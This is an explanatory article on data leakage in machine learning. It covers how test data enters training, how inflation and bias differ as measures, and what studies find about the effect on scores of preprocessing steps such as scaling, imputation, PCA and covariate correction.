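# Training on evaluation data in machine learning: how test data gets into training, how much each route inflates scores, and how preprocessing leakage differs

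## Held-out scores, leakage, and how the size of a leak is measured

Training on evaluation data is the error of using information about the rows reserved for testing a model while building that model. The score on those rows then no longer describes how the model will do on new cases, and it is usually too high. Practitioners mostly call this data leakage, though they tend to call it contamination when the test is a public set of questions for language models. The error can be as subtle as a column average that an analyst computed before dividing the data, or as blatant as exam questions and their answers in the text used to train a chatbot. Such leaks distort scores by very different amounts. To compare them, we need to know what a held-out score estimates, what counts as a leak, and which score to subtract from which.

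### Training set, validation fold and test set

Supervised learning starts from a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient. Some columns hold features, such as age and blood pressure, and one holds the label, the answer that the model has to predict. Before fitting anything, a careful analyst divides the rows into three sets. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training set. The analyst then uses the validation set to compare settings, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. The analyst uses the test set only after all of this is finished, to compute the score to report. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) note in *Don't Push the Button!* that the literature often says "validation set" for what they call the test set.

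Holding rows back leaves less data for training, so analysts with small tables often use k-fold cross-validation. With 1,000 rows and k = 5, the computer shuffles the rows into five folds of 200, fits a model on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until it has scored a model on every fold. Each row gets a prediction from a model trained without it, and the analyst averages the five scores. "Stratified" folds have the same mix of labels as the whole table. If the analyst also wants to choose settings, nested cross-validation repeats that choice inside each outer training portion, so the outer fold never influences it.

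### Why untouched rows give an honest score

Model evaluation aims to estimate the generalisation error, which is a model's expected loss on a new row from the population of interest, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. For a model f, features x, label y and loss ℓ, it is E[ℓ(y, f(x))]. Nobody can compute this on real data without the whole population, but the mean loss on held-out rows can estimate it. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, explain when this estimate is unbiased. If f is fixed before anyone uses the held-out rows, and those rows are independent draws from the population, then each row is equivalent to a new one, so its expected loss is the generalisation error. The mean of the held-out losses has the same expected value. The argument holds for any algorithm and any number of features, whether the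 model is good or bad.

The held-out estimate requires f to be independent of the held-out rows. If a model stores every training row with its label and guesses on anything else, adding the held-out rows to its store reduces the held-out error to zero, while the error on new rows stays at the level of guessing. Mean-centring, Moscovich and Rosset's simplest example, also violates this condition when each column's average is taken over all N rows, but the effect is much smaller. Each held-out row pulls the average slightly towards itself, so its centred values have variance σ²(1 − 1/N), whereas those of a new row centred with the same average have variance σ²(1 + 1/N). At N = 10 the factors are 0.9 and 1.1. At N = 1,000 they are 0.999 and 1.001, a difference that would be hard to notice.

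Even without leakage, five-fold cross-validation estimates the error of models trained on four fifths of the rows, not on all of them. Its score can also be noisy, and the usual error bar is too narrow because the folds share most of their training rows, which makes their scores dependent. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) computed the standard 95% interval from five folds on about 1,800 datasets and compared it with the score on half of the rows, withheld beforehand. The interval contained that score only about 55% of the time. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by √5 raised this to roughly 87%.

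### AUC on five rows

Most measurements of leakage on tabular data use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives five patients these risk scores.

| Patient | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | ill | 0.9 |
| B | ill | 0.4 |
| C | healthy | 0.6 |
| D | healthy | 0.3 |
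| E | healthy | 0.1 |

Two ill and three healthy patients make six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. A outranks all three healthy patients, and B outranks D and E but not C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and an "AUC point" is 0.01. Only the order matters, so halving every score changes nothing, and the analyst need not pick a threshold above which to call someone ill. The argument for unbiasedness also applies to AUC, with pairs of held-out rows in place of single rows. With few rows, changing one score can change the AUC a lot. If B had scored 0.7, the AUC would have risen by 17 points.

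### What counts as leakage

Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the label) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from", a definition that later authors keep citing. Their remedy is a learn-predict separation, in which the analyst does all learning from data without using the rows to be predicted. For a pipeline with preprocessing, Moscovich and Rosset explain that the analyst should fit the transformation on the training rows alone, fit the model on the transformed training rows, then apply both to the held-out rows without refitting. In cross-validation, the analyst repeats the whole sequence from scratch for every split.

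Kaufman and colleagues' definition depends on the word "legitimately", and what counts as legitimate depends on what the model is for. Apicella and colleagues give the example of transductive learning, where the task is to label only one fixed, known set of rows. The analyst may use the features of those rows freely, because there will be no new cases to label. The same code would cause a leak in ordinary (inductive) learning.

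For measurement a slightly wider wording is handier: leakage is any use, in building a model, of information about the held-out rows that would not be available for a new case. The column average above says next to nothing about anyone's label, so it fits badly under a definition phrased in terms of the target. It still violates the independence on which the held-out score rests. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, separates leaks of test features alone, leaks of test labels, and reuse of whole rows. Adding two routes that Sharma's experiments leave out gives five things that can cross the split:

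- Test features alone. An analyst rescales a column, or fills its gaps with the median, using every row.
- Test labels. An analyst keeps the twenty columns that correlate best with the label over the whole table, test rows included.
- Held-out scores. Someone tries fifty settings, looks at the test score of each, and reports the best.
- Whole rows, features and label together. The table contains duplicates, or the analyst multiplied the rare cases before splitting and copies landed on both sides.
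- Related rows. A second scan of the same patient, a twin, or the next day's reading from the same sensor sits in the training set.

Apicella and colleagues would not include held-out scores in that list. They argue that reusing a test set is a multiple-comparisons problem, a bias in the evaluation, because no knowledge passes from the test data to the training stage. That is true of the fitting algorithm, but the analyst's choice of model depends on the test rows, so f is no longer fixed independently of them. The proof of unbiasedness fails at the same step, which is a good reason to keep the case under leakage.

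### Overfitting, illegitimate features and changed populations

Three other problems can also make a model disappoint, and people often file them under the same word.

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training rows, so it scores much higher on them than on held-out data. With a clean test set, the evaluation is still accurate because the held-out score is correctly low. Leakage corrupts the held-out score that would have revealed the overfitting. The two problems coincide only when there is no test set and the analyst reports the training score.

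A model may also use a feature that gives the answer away or won't be available at prediction time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient took anti-hypertensive drugs. The problem is in a column, so even a perfect split of the rows can give a worthless score. Spotting the problem takes knowledge of the field. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage, as researchers who follow Kaufman and colleagues generally do, but it is a different fault from test rows getting into training.

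A model's score can also drop because the population changes. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia models that worked on images from the hospital that supplied the training data but failed on another hospital's. The original score may have been right for the first hospital, but it counts as leakage if the paper claimed that the detector would work in hospitals generally, because the test then used the wrong population. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about brain scans from several sites. Training on data from the test site is leakage if the model is meant for new sites, but not if it is meant for the sites already in the study.

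### The eight types of Kapoor and Narayanan

Most recent work uses the taxonomy from Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, which covers all of these neighbouring problems. They define leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between features and label that arises from how someone collected, sampled or preprocessed the data.

| Code | Type | What crosses the split |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 | No test set | Everything; there is no split |
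| L1.2 | Preprocessing on training and test rows together | Test features, or whole rows if the step is oversampling |
| L1.3 | Feature selection on training and test rows together | Test labels |
| L1.4 | Duplicates | Whole rows |
| L2 | Illegitimate features | Nothing; a column gives the label away |
| L3.1 | Temporal leakage: test rows older than training rows | Information from the future |
| L3.2 | Training and test rows that depend on each other | Related rows |
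| L3.3 | Sampling bias in the test set | Nothing; the test rows misrepresent the population |

Two features of the scheme matter when measuring the size of leaks. First, choosing settings by their test scores has no code of its own, although it clearly falls under L1, the lack of a clean separation between training and test data. Second, L1.2 covers both filling gaps with a median and oversampling (multiplying the rare cases), which copies labelled rows across the split. These two errors happen at the same point in a pipeline but have little else in common.

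In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total. They regard this as a lower bound, because fields use different words for the error, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most of the reviews read only the text of papers and not the code. The running version of the list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes 648 affected papers, drawn from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Its table dates from May 2024, and the figures were unchanged in July 2026. The total reflects where reviewers have looked as much as how common the error is. One review of legal prediction, which faulted 156 of the 171 papers it examined, accounts for almost a quarter of the total.

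A count of papers with leakage also doesn't show how much it affected their results. Kapoor and Narayanan reworked the studies in which complex models had beaten logistic regression at predicting civil war, and reported in 2023 that leakage accounted for the advantage in every one. In other papers, removing the leak may lower the score by only a thousandth of a point, so the effect has to be measured in each case.

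### Two numbers that people call "the effect"

Suppose a leaky procedure gets a held-out score of L and builds a model that would score T_L on the whole population. The same procedure without the leak gets a held-out score of C and builds a model that would score T_C on the whole population. Researchers have used two different subtractions to measure the leak's effect.

Inflation is L − C, the leaky score minus the clean score on the same split. Bias is L − T_L, the leaky score minus the true performance of the model that produced it. Moscovich and Rosset define their effect as a bias in units of error, so a negative value means the estimate is optimistic. They point out that an earlier paper, *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation* (Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, 2015), instead compared the errors of two pipelines, one that prepared the data on the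 full dataset and one that prepared it inside each fold.

The two numbers are related. If the clean score is unbiased, C equals T_C on average, and so

inflation = (L − T_L) + (T_L − T_C) = bias + change in the model's real quality.

A leak can change how good the model actually is, and inflation includes that change but bias does not. Some invented numbers show how much the two can differ.

| Situation | L | T_L | C | Inflation | Bias |
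|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten settings by test score; clean arm takes a setting at random | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Same leak; clean arm picks the best setting by nested cross-validation | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leaky feature selection lets in useless columns and pushes out good ones | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The top two rows have the same leak, but the reported inflation differs fivefold because the baselines differ. Most of the 0.05 is the ordinary benefit of trying ten settings, which an analyst without the leak would also have had. The bottom row is more worrying for readers of published comparisons, because the measured inflation is zero even though the score is four points too high.

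In Roth's experiment on choosing among model configurations, the leaky arm takes the best of several by test score and the clean arm takes one at random, so the measured gap includes some real improvement. Roth acknowledges this and later tries to split the gap into exploited noise and genuine differences between models. Elsewhere, Roth calls the figures for this class of leak lower bounds because the clean baseline may itself be too high. The baseline can involve some selection on the validation folds, and random folds can scatter related rows. Those reasons are sound, but when the baseline is a random pick, the real improvement inflates the estimate of the leak, so "lower bound" is too strong.

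Bias is harder to measure than inflation because it depends on T_L, and computing T_L requires the population. Researchers can compute it in a simulation, where they wrote the distribution, but on real data they can at best approximate it with a very large reserve of untouched rows. Measuring inflation takes only a second run of the same code. The three studies that compare several leaks under one protocol all report inflation.

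### d_z and the noise floor

An average inflation over many datasets can come from a small, steady effect or from a few wild ones. To distinguish them, Roth reports a standardised effect size next to the raw difference. The formula, as Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives it for paired measurements, divides the mean of the differences by their standard deviation:

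d_z = mean inflation across datasets / standard deviation of that inflation.

d_z describes how consistent a leak's effect is across datasets. If a leak inflates scores on five datasets by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.007, and d_z is about 2.8. If the inflations are −0.10, 0.00, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10, the mean is still 0.02, but the standard deviation is about 0.079 and d_z falls to 0.25. A leak worth a tenth of an AUC point can therefore have a large d_z if it adds that tenth on nearly every dataset. Roth warns of this, and also that d_z values from different subsets of datasets are not directly comparable, because the standard deviation changes with the collection.

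Roth ran a placebo test to see how much scores vary without leakage, comparing two clean pipelines that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Logistic regression gave identical results. Random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, had a median standard deviation across seeds of 0.0027 AUC, and in about one comparison in ten a new seed changed which algorithm scored higher. Roth therefore treats any inflation below about 0.003 AUC, or any d_z below 0.06, as possibly caused by the seed.

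That floor is sensible for a single forest on a single dataset, but less so for averages. Seed noise largely cancels over two thousand datasets, so a mean of 0.001 could be real, and seeds cannot explain any difference for logistic regression. In any one project, though, the arbitrary choice of seed will hide a leak whose effect is smaller than 0.003.

### Three studies with several leaks under one protocol

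Roth has by far the widest corpus, with 2,047 tables that have a yes-or-no label, mainly from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning datasets. They range from 100 to 946,799 rows, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. Each core experiment runs a clean and a leaky workflow on the same data, with the same five stratified folds and the same seed, and a single code change introduces the leak. The main models are logistic regression and random forests, and four others are used in experiments about a model's capacity to memorise. Roth groups the leaks by the mechanism that determines their size. Estimation leaks come from scalers and similar steps, selection leaks from choices made by held-out score, memorisation leaks from copied rows, and boundary leaks from splits that ignore time or group. A separate experiment on 129 datasets with time-related columns addresses the boundary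 class.

Roth used a hash to assign each dataset to a discovery half or a confirmation half, and wrote down directional predictions for 13 experiments before running them, which gives the paper some protection against hindsight. Roth is the sole author and develops a software package designed to prevent leakage, and the raw result files were not yet public when the paper appeared in May 2026. The tabular datasets are mostly tidy academic benchmarks, and Roth says medical records and financial series may behave differently.

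Sharma's benchmark is small and tightly controlled. It has eight datasets, six public and two synthetic, with between 150 and 6,366 rows. Five leaks, three kinds of model (logistic regression, five-nearest-neighbours and a random forest) and five random 75/25 splits give 600 pairs of clean and leaky runs. Sharma did not tune any settings, so as not to mix in another leak. The interventions were these:

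- fitting a scaler on all rows;
- deleting 20% of the entries at random and filling the gaps with medians from all rows;
- adding exact copies of 20% of the test rows to the training set;
- adding 150 to 300 columns of pure noise and then choosing the best 25 columns with all the labels;
- adding a meaningless category with about five rows per value and replacing each value by its average label over the whole table.

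The last two rely on columns that Sharma planted, so they show how large the effect of such a leak can be, but not its typical size. Runs on the same dataset are not independent, so Sharma rightly averaged the 15 runs for each leak and dataset and based the statistics on the resulting eight numbers per leak. With only eight datasets, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/256, before any correction for testing five leaks. Four of the eight tasks also had clean AUCs above 0.98, which left almost no room for a leak to raise them.

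Rosenblatt and colleagues used four collections of brain scans of children and young people, the smallest with 424 to 605 usable participants depending on the measure and the largest with nearly 8,000. For each participant they computed how strongly the activity in each pair of 268 brain regions correlates, giving 35,778 features. The data therefore have between several and several dozen features per participant, whereas a typical table in Roth's corpus has a hundred rows per feature. From these features they predicted age, attention problems and a reasoning score by ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Their gold-standard pipeline kept families together in the folds and did everything else inside the folds: choosing the top 5% of features, removing the influence of covariates such as head motion, and correcting for the scanning site. They compared it with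 five leaks: feature selection, covariate removal and site correction on all participants, families split across folds, and duplicated participants. They repeated the cross-validation 100 times for each pipeline.

Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted numbers rather than classes, so they could not use AUC. They report r, the correlation between predicted and true values, and q², which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. Adding a constant to every prediction leaves r unchanged but lowers q², or raises it if the predictions were off by that constant. Neither measure converts into AUC points, so the three studies can be compared on the order in which leaks rank and, roughly, on whether an effect is negligible, but not on the figures themselves.

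The three studies also overlap less than they appear to. Copied rows and feature selection with labels are the only leaks that all three tested. Neither Sharma nor Rosenblatt and colleagues tested tuning on held-out scores, and Rosenblatt and colleagues also left out label-free reduction of the number of features. Even the same leak at the same stated rate can differ between studies. Sharma's "20% duplicates" puts copies of exactly 20% of the test rows into training. Rosenblatt and colleagues' "20%" adds 200 repeats to 1,000 participants before splitting, so 400 of the 1,200 rows have a duplicate. With five folds, about 80% of those rows have their duplicate in the training set when they are tested, so roughly 27% of all test rows have a copy in training.

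## Scaling, imputation and other label-free preprocessing before the split

Before training a model on a table, analysts usually rescale columns so that income in euros does not outweigh age in years, fill in missing values, merge rare categories, and drop columns that hardly vary. Many of these steps use something calculated from the data, such as an average or a list of columns to keep. Calculating it from all the rows before the split leaks information about the test rows into training. Steps that treat each row separately, such as taking a logarithm or converting units, cannot cause this leak.

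Preprocessing is label-free when it uses only the features. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether label-free steps must come after the split. In 2015 Hornung and colleagues noted that some experts wanted every step repeated inside cross-validation, which few analysts did in practice, while others wanted this only for steps that use the labels.

### Standardising a column

Standardisation replaces each value x with z = (x − m)/s, where m is the column's mean and s its standard deviation. Leakage occurs when the analyst computes m and s from all the rows before splitting. To avoid it, the analyst computes them from the training rows alone and applies them to both the training and held-out rows. Five-fold cross-validation therefore needs five pairs of m and s, one for each training portion.

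Suppose that 99 training patients have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a blood test, and the one held-out patient has a value of 3. Including that patient when computing the scaling statistics raises the mean to 3/100 = 0.03, the variance to about 1.08 and the standard deviation to about 1.04. The patient's standardised value is then 2.86 instead of 3. With 10,000 rows it would be above 2.99. As with mean-centring, a new patient's value would not have affected the statistics used to scale it.

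Standardising the held-out rows with their own mean and standard deviation often fails, Hornung and colleagues explain, because those numbers are noisy when there are few test rows, and a clinic that sees one patient at a time cannot compute them. Reusing the training rows' values avoids both problems. This is easy for a mean or a cut-off but harder for other methods. For instance, laboratories often force all their gene-expression arrays to share one distribution of values, so a new array has to be adjusted to match the distribution of the training arrays.

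Modern libraries automate the correct procedure. In scikit-learn, a Python library, a "pipeline" bundles the scaler with the model and refits both in every fold. Moscovich and Rosset list similar tools for R and Spark. They also point out that the user guide of LIBSVM, a widely used package for support vector machines, recommended scaling the whole dataset before cross-validation, and that analysts often receive data that someone else has processed.

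### Which models a leaked scale can affect

Some models give the same predictions however the analyst scales the features. Ordinary least squares with an intercept fits a line ŷ = α + βx. If the analyst replaces x with x′ = (x − a)/b, the same line becomes ŷ = (α + βa) + (βb)x′. Every line in x is also a line in x′ and vice versa, so the best-fitting line is the same and gives every row the same prediction. This holds whether a and b come from the training rows, all the rows or another dataset.

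Decision trees are unaffected for a similar reason. A tree splits the rows with rules such as "income below 30,000", and after rescaling, the rule "x′ below (30,000 − a)/b" splits them in the same way.

A leaked scale can only matter when the model depends on the relative sizes of coefficients or columns. Ridge regression penalises the square of each coefficient. The coefficient on the rescaled column is βb, so its penalty is proportional to b²β², and a standard deviation that is 4% too large raises the penalty on that column by about 8%. In nearest-neighbour methods, b determines how much each column counts in the distance between rows. The leaked mean has no effect in either case, because ridge regression normally doesn't penalise the intercept and a constant cancels in the difference between two rows. In the blood-test example, only the 4% change in the standard deviation could therefore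 affect a prediction.

This immunity applies only to rescaling. Imputation, merging categories and reducing the number of columns change what the columns contain, so they can affect any model.

### "It uses no labels, so it is harmless"

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman make the best-known case for allowing label-free steps before the split in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They tell readers to cross-validate the entire sequence of modelling steps but allow an exception, which Moscovich and Rosset quote: "initial unsupervised screening steps can be done before samples are left out". Their example is keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50 samples. Since this filter ignores the class labels, it cannot favour features that happen to match the labels of the held-out rows.

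Label-free preprocessing can't inflate scores through chance matches with held-out labels. But Moscovich and Rosset argue that for a score to be valid, the model must not depend on the held-out rows' features either.

They checked the 20 papers in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018 that evaluated a predictive model by cross-validation or a similar split, and found that seven had run a label-free step on the whole dataset before splitting it. Three had filtered categories by how often they occurred, two had standardised, one had cut a variable at percentiles of the full data, and one had reduced the number of columns with principal component analysis. They warn that they may have misjudged some papers because they were reading far from their own field.

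They measure the damage as a bias in units of error:

bias = E[held-out error − generalisation error].

If the step ignores the order of the rows, as nearly all such steps do, they prove that this simplifies to a comparison of two rows:

bias = E[ℓ(y₁, f(T(x₁))) − ℓ(y₂, f(T(x₂)))].

Here T is the transformation, f is the fitted model, row 1 is a held-out row that was used to compute T, and row 2 is a new row that was not. A positive bias means the model looks worse than it is. The formula also covers K-fold cross-validation, with the appropriate numbers of training and held-out rows.

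### Three ordinary steps that bias the score

Moscovich and Rosset begin with the textbook's example, variance filtering. They simulate an outcome that is a sum of p features with random coefficients, where a few features vary more than the rest. The analyst keeps the eight columns with the highest variance over all the rows, then fits a linear regression. In their 2019 experiments, with 100 or 1,000 features and between 15 and 150 training rows, the held-out error was higher than the generalisation error in every setting. A column can be selected partly because the held-out row has an extreme value in it, and that value magnifies the effect of any error in the fitted coefficient. A new row has more ordinary values in the selected columns, so the model predicts it better than the held-out error suggested.

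Here the filter makes the model look worse than it is, rather than giving it the unfair advantage the textbook warns about. This can still lead to a bad decision. With 100 heavy-tailed features and 20 to 25 training rows, the model's held-out error was worse than that of always predicting zero, although its true error was better, so an analyst who trusted the held-out score would have discarded the better model.

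For a simpler version, with a single selected column and one held-out row, they derive the bias exactly:

bias = E[((p − 1) · r² · ‖X₂‖²/‖X₁‖² − 1) · (x² − 1)].

X₁ is the selected column in the training rows, X₂ is any other column, r is the correlation between them, and x is the held-out row's value in the selected column. The last factor is positive on average because the filter tends to select columns in which x is large. The first factor is the distortion that the p − 1 omitted features cause in the fitted coefficient, minus the benefit of including the selected feature. Since r² averages 1/n, the distortion grows like p/n. The bias goes to zero as the number of rows n increases with p fixed. If p increases with n fixed, the ratio of the bias to p/n approaches 1, so the bias has no upper limit.

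In this model the outcome is a sum of p terms, and always guessing zero gives an error of p. The bias of p/n in the last result is therefore only 1/n of that error, or 2% with 50 training rows.

Their second example is merging rare categories. Suppose a column has C equally common categories, each with its own typical outcome. The analyst merges every category with only one row in the whole table into a "rare" group. The model predicts zero for that group and, for every other category, the average outcome of its training rows. Without noise, that average is exactly right, so only rows in the rare group produce errors.

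Now train on n rows and hold out one. The held-out row counts towards its own category, so a single training row of the same category is enough to keep it out of the rare group. It ends up there only if no training row shares its category, which has probability (1 − 1/C)ⁿ. A new row took no part in the count, so it needs two rows of its category in the table. The difference between the two probabilities is the bias:

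−(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ ≈ −(n/C) · exp(−n/C).

The bias is worst when there are as many rows as categories, n = C. It is then −exp(−1), or about −0.37, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. The held-out error is about 0.37, half the true error of about 0.74. With five rows per category the bias is about −0.03, and with ten it is below 0.001 in size.

Noise can reverse the sign of the bias. A category with one training row gets a prediction based on one noisy outcome. If the noise is larger than the differences between categories, predicting zero would be safer, so keeping the held-out row out of the rare group makes its prediction worse. In simulations with 20 categories and a cut-off of four rows, Moscovich and Rosset found biases of both signs, depending on the noise and on the number of held-out rows.

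The third example is rescaling before the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. A held-out row with a large value in some column raises the column's estimated standard deviation. After division by that number, the column needs a larger coefficient, which the lasso shrinks more. The model then understates the effect of the column in which the held-out row is extreme. For a simplified lasso without noise, Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias is always positive, so the model looks worse than it is. Their simulations of the full lasso also showed a positive bias with five features, but with 10,000 features the held-out error was no longer consistently higher than the true error.

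In all three examples, the bias fades as rows are added and everything else stays fixed, but this is not true of every label-free step. Moscovich and Rosset construct a transformation that leaves a row unchanged if it occurs in the dataset and replaces any other row with a fixed point x₀. Suppose y = x and a linear regression learns this perfectly. The held-out rows are in the dataset, so they pass through unchanged and the held-out error is zero. New rows all become x₀, so the model predicts the same number for each, and its error is at least the variance of y, however many rows the dataset has.

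Nobody would use that transformation on purpose, but it shows that leakage depends on how much a transformation retains about individual rows. A column mean converges as rows accumulate and soon barely depends on any one of them, but a transformation that can memorise rows may keep depending on them however many there are. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, may be one such transformation. Apicella and colleagues cite a review of Alzheimer's studies that lists training an autoencoder on all the scans before splitting them among the causes of leakage.

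### What experiments found for scaling

Moscovich and Rosset left open how large these biases are on real data. For scaling, experiments over more than a decade have consistently found little bias. In 2015 Hornung and colleagues took 12 gene-expression datasets, each with 20 to 100 samples and more than 20,000 features, and normalised the arrays either once on all samples (leaky) or anew in each training portion (clean). Their measure of bias, one minus the ratio of the leaky error to the clean error, never exceeded 0.0064 when averaged over the datasets, so the leaky error was on average at most about 0.6% lower. But they set the measure to zero whenever the leaky error was higher, so their results cannot show the pessimistic bias that Moscovich and Rosset found for variance filtering.

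Demircioğlu (2024), in *The effect of feature normalization methods in radiomics*, tested seven ways of scaling on 15 datasets of measurements from medical scans, such as the texture of a tumour. The datasets had 51 to 922 patients, and 13 of them had more features than patients. Scaling before cross-validation usually raised or lowered the mean AUC by about 0.001. On single datasets the difference often reached 0.01, and the largest was 0.022, for a transformation that squashes extreme values with the hyperbolic tangent. Both arms also picked the best-scoring model in each repeat, which is another leak, so the differences show what leaky scaling adds to that leak. The choice of scaling method mattered more than where the analyst fitted it, and changed the AUC by up to 0.051 on one dataset.

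The two studies from 2026 agree. Sharma measured a mean inflation of −0.01 AUC points for scaling, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.03. One of the three models in that average was a random forest, which Sharma included as a control because it cannot respond to rescaling. If the forest contributed nothing, the average of the other two models is still only about −0.012 points. Roth found no difference to three decimals on 2,047 datasets, and only small ones for most other steps:

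| Step that uses all rows | Datasets | Inflation (AUC) | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising, logistic regression | 2,047 | 0.000 | −0.02 |
| Standardising, random forest | 2,047 | 0.000 | −0.05 |
| Removing outliers, 10% | 2,047 | 0.000 | −0.03 |
| Removing outliers, 30% | 2,047 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Encoding categories as numbers, logistic regression | 1,029 | +0.0006 | +0.01 |
| Binning, logistic regression | 1,063 | +0.0004 | +0.05 |
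| Principal component analysis | 1,930 | +0.001 | +0.08 |
| Scaling, encoding and PCA in a chain | 2,047 | −0.007 | −0.15 |

Roth puts probability calibration (+0.001) in the same group, though calibrators learn from labels. The usual calibrators keep the cases in nearly the same order, so this leak could hardly change AUC.

The last row of the table contradicts the paper's abstract, which puts every effect in this group within 0.005 AUC of zero. The chained pipeline's effect is −0.007, which is outside that limit and larger in size than Roth's noise floor of 0.003. The negative sign is reassuring because an analyst who made this mistake would have reported a score slightly below the clean one. Roth suggests that the clean pipeline scores higher because it adapts to each fold. The drop may instead come from the handicap in the variance-filtering example, where held-out rows look extreme along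 directions they helped to choose, although PCA alone produced no such drop. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Filling gaps and reducing columns

Imputation replaces missing values with estimates, such as a column median or a nearest-neighbour prediction, and it can take more computing time than fitting the model. Jaeger, Tierney and Simon (2020), in *When to Impute?*, asked whether analysts could save that time by imputing once before cross-validation. They generated data with 10 useful features and 10 to 490 useless ones, then deleted values so that 90% of the rows had at least one gap. They filled the gaps from the nearest neighbours, fitted a lasso, and checked each R² score (the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains) against 10,000 fresh rows.

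When the fresh rows came from the same population as the training rows, imputing before splitting into folds overstated R² by only about 0.001 on average, and imputing inside the folds understated it by 0.002 to 0.003. On 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, the two estimates differed by less than 0.001. Imputing first was about eleven times faster in the simulations, and the final models were practically identical. Sharma (2026) found an inflation of −0.11 AUC points for median imputation, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.02, which includes zero.

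The evidence on principal component analysis (PCA) is less reassuring. PCA replaces the columns with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variance as possible. In 2015 Hornung and colleagues ran it before cross-validation on 20 biomedical datasets with 30 to 121 samples and up to 485,563 features. For random forests, the leaky error was on average 4% to 11% lower than the clean error, depending on the number of components and folds, so a true 30% error rate might appear as 27%. The gap was much larger on several individual datasets. For linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, the gap disappeared with ten or more components.

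The averages depend on a few datasets. With ten components and three folds, the gap for random forests was 9%, but it fell below 1% when Hornung and colleagues left out the three datasets whose clean error changed most with the number of folds. Some of the gap may not be leakage, because PCA on all samples estimates the components from more data than PCA on two thirds of them, which slightly improves the leaky pipeline's real accuracy.

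Roth's 2026 result of +0.001 for PCA comes from tables that typically have far more rows than features, while Hornung and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of features per row. With 50 samples and 50,000 features, each sample pulls the components noticeably towards itself, so a new sample lands closer to the centre than the held-out samples that were included when PCA was fitted. With 1,900 rows and 18 features, no single row has much influence. The ratio of features to rows probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

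### Correcting for sites and covariates

In 2024, Rosenblatt and colleagues tested leaky versions of two common adjustments to brain-imaging features. Correcting for scanning site using data from all participants changed the correlation r by no more than 0.01.

Covariate regression removes the part of each feature that a linear model can predict from variables such as head motion. Doing this on all participants before the split lowered r on the study's smallest dataset by 0.02 for age, 0.06 for attention problems and 0.09 for reasoning. It was the only leak in the study that consistently lowered performance. Legitimate analysis choices can change r by similar amounts. For example, leaving out covariate regression altogether raised r by 0.05 to 0.06 on the same data.

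Arithmetic may explain the direction. Regressing head motion out of each feature across all participants leaves the two exactly uncorrelated in the full sample. If a feature still has a slight positive correlation with head motion in the training rows, it must have a negative one in the held-out rows. When the label also correlates with head motion, a model that uses the leftover correlation will predict in the wrong direction on the held-out rows.

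Two earlier studies support fitting the correction on the training rows. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (2022) advises never removing covariates from training and test data jointly, based on theory and experiments on simulated data and brain scans. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2021) predicted sex from brain activity while removing the effects of age and brain size, and found that regression inside the folds gave a score closer to the performance on outside data. Neither Roth nor Sharma tested covariate correction.

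### Shifted test data, small samples and very many features

Nearly all the reassuring results come from experiments that draw the held-out and training rows at random from one table. Jaeger and colleagues also simulated the case where a model is applied to a new group, such as a hospital whose patients have different average values. They put ten groups in the training data and an eleventh in the fresh data, and held out whole groups during cross-validation. Imputing before cross-validation overstated R² by about 0.01, when the true value averaged around 0.37. This happened because rows in the held-out group had served as neighbours for filling that group's own missing values, while rows in the new group could not.

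In the setting with ten useless features, more training data barely reduced the bias from imputing before the split. The estimate was 0.011 too high with 100 training rows and 0.010 too high with 5,000. With imputation inside the folds, it was 0.011 too low with 100 rows but only 0.001 too low with 5,000. But Jaeger and colleagues note that imputing first gave the less variable estimate and a slightly smaller typical total error (0.056 against 0.057). They recommend imputing inside the folds when an analyst wants an unbiased score and cannot rule out a different population. That seems right, and another reason is that pooling many studies averages out random errors but not a shared bias.

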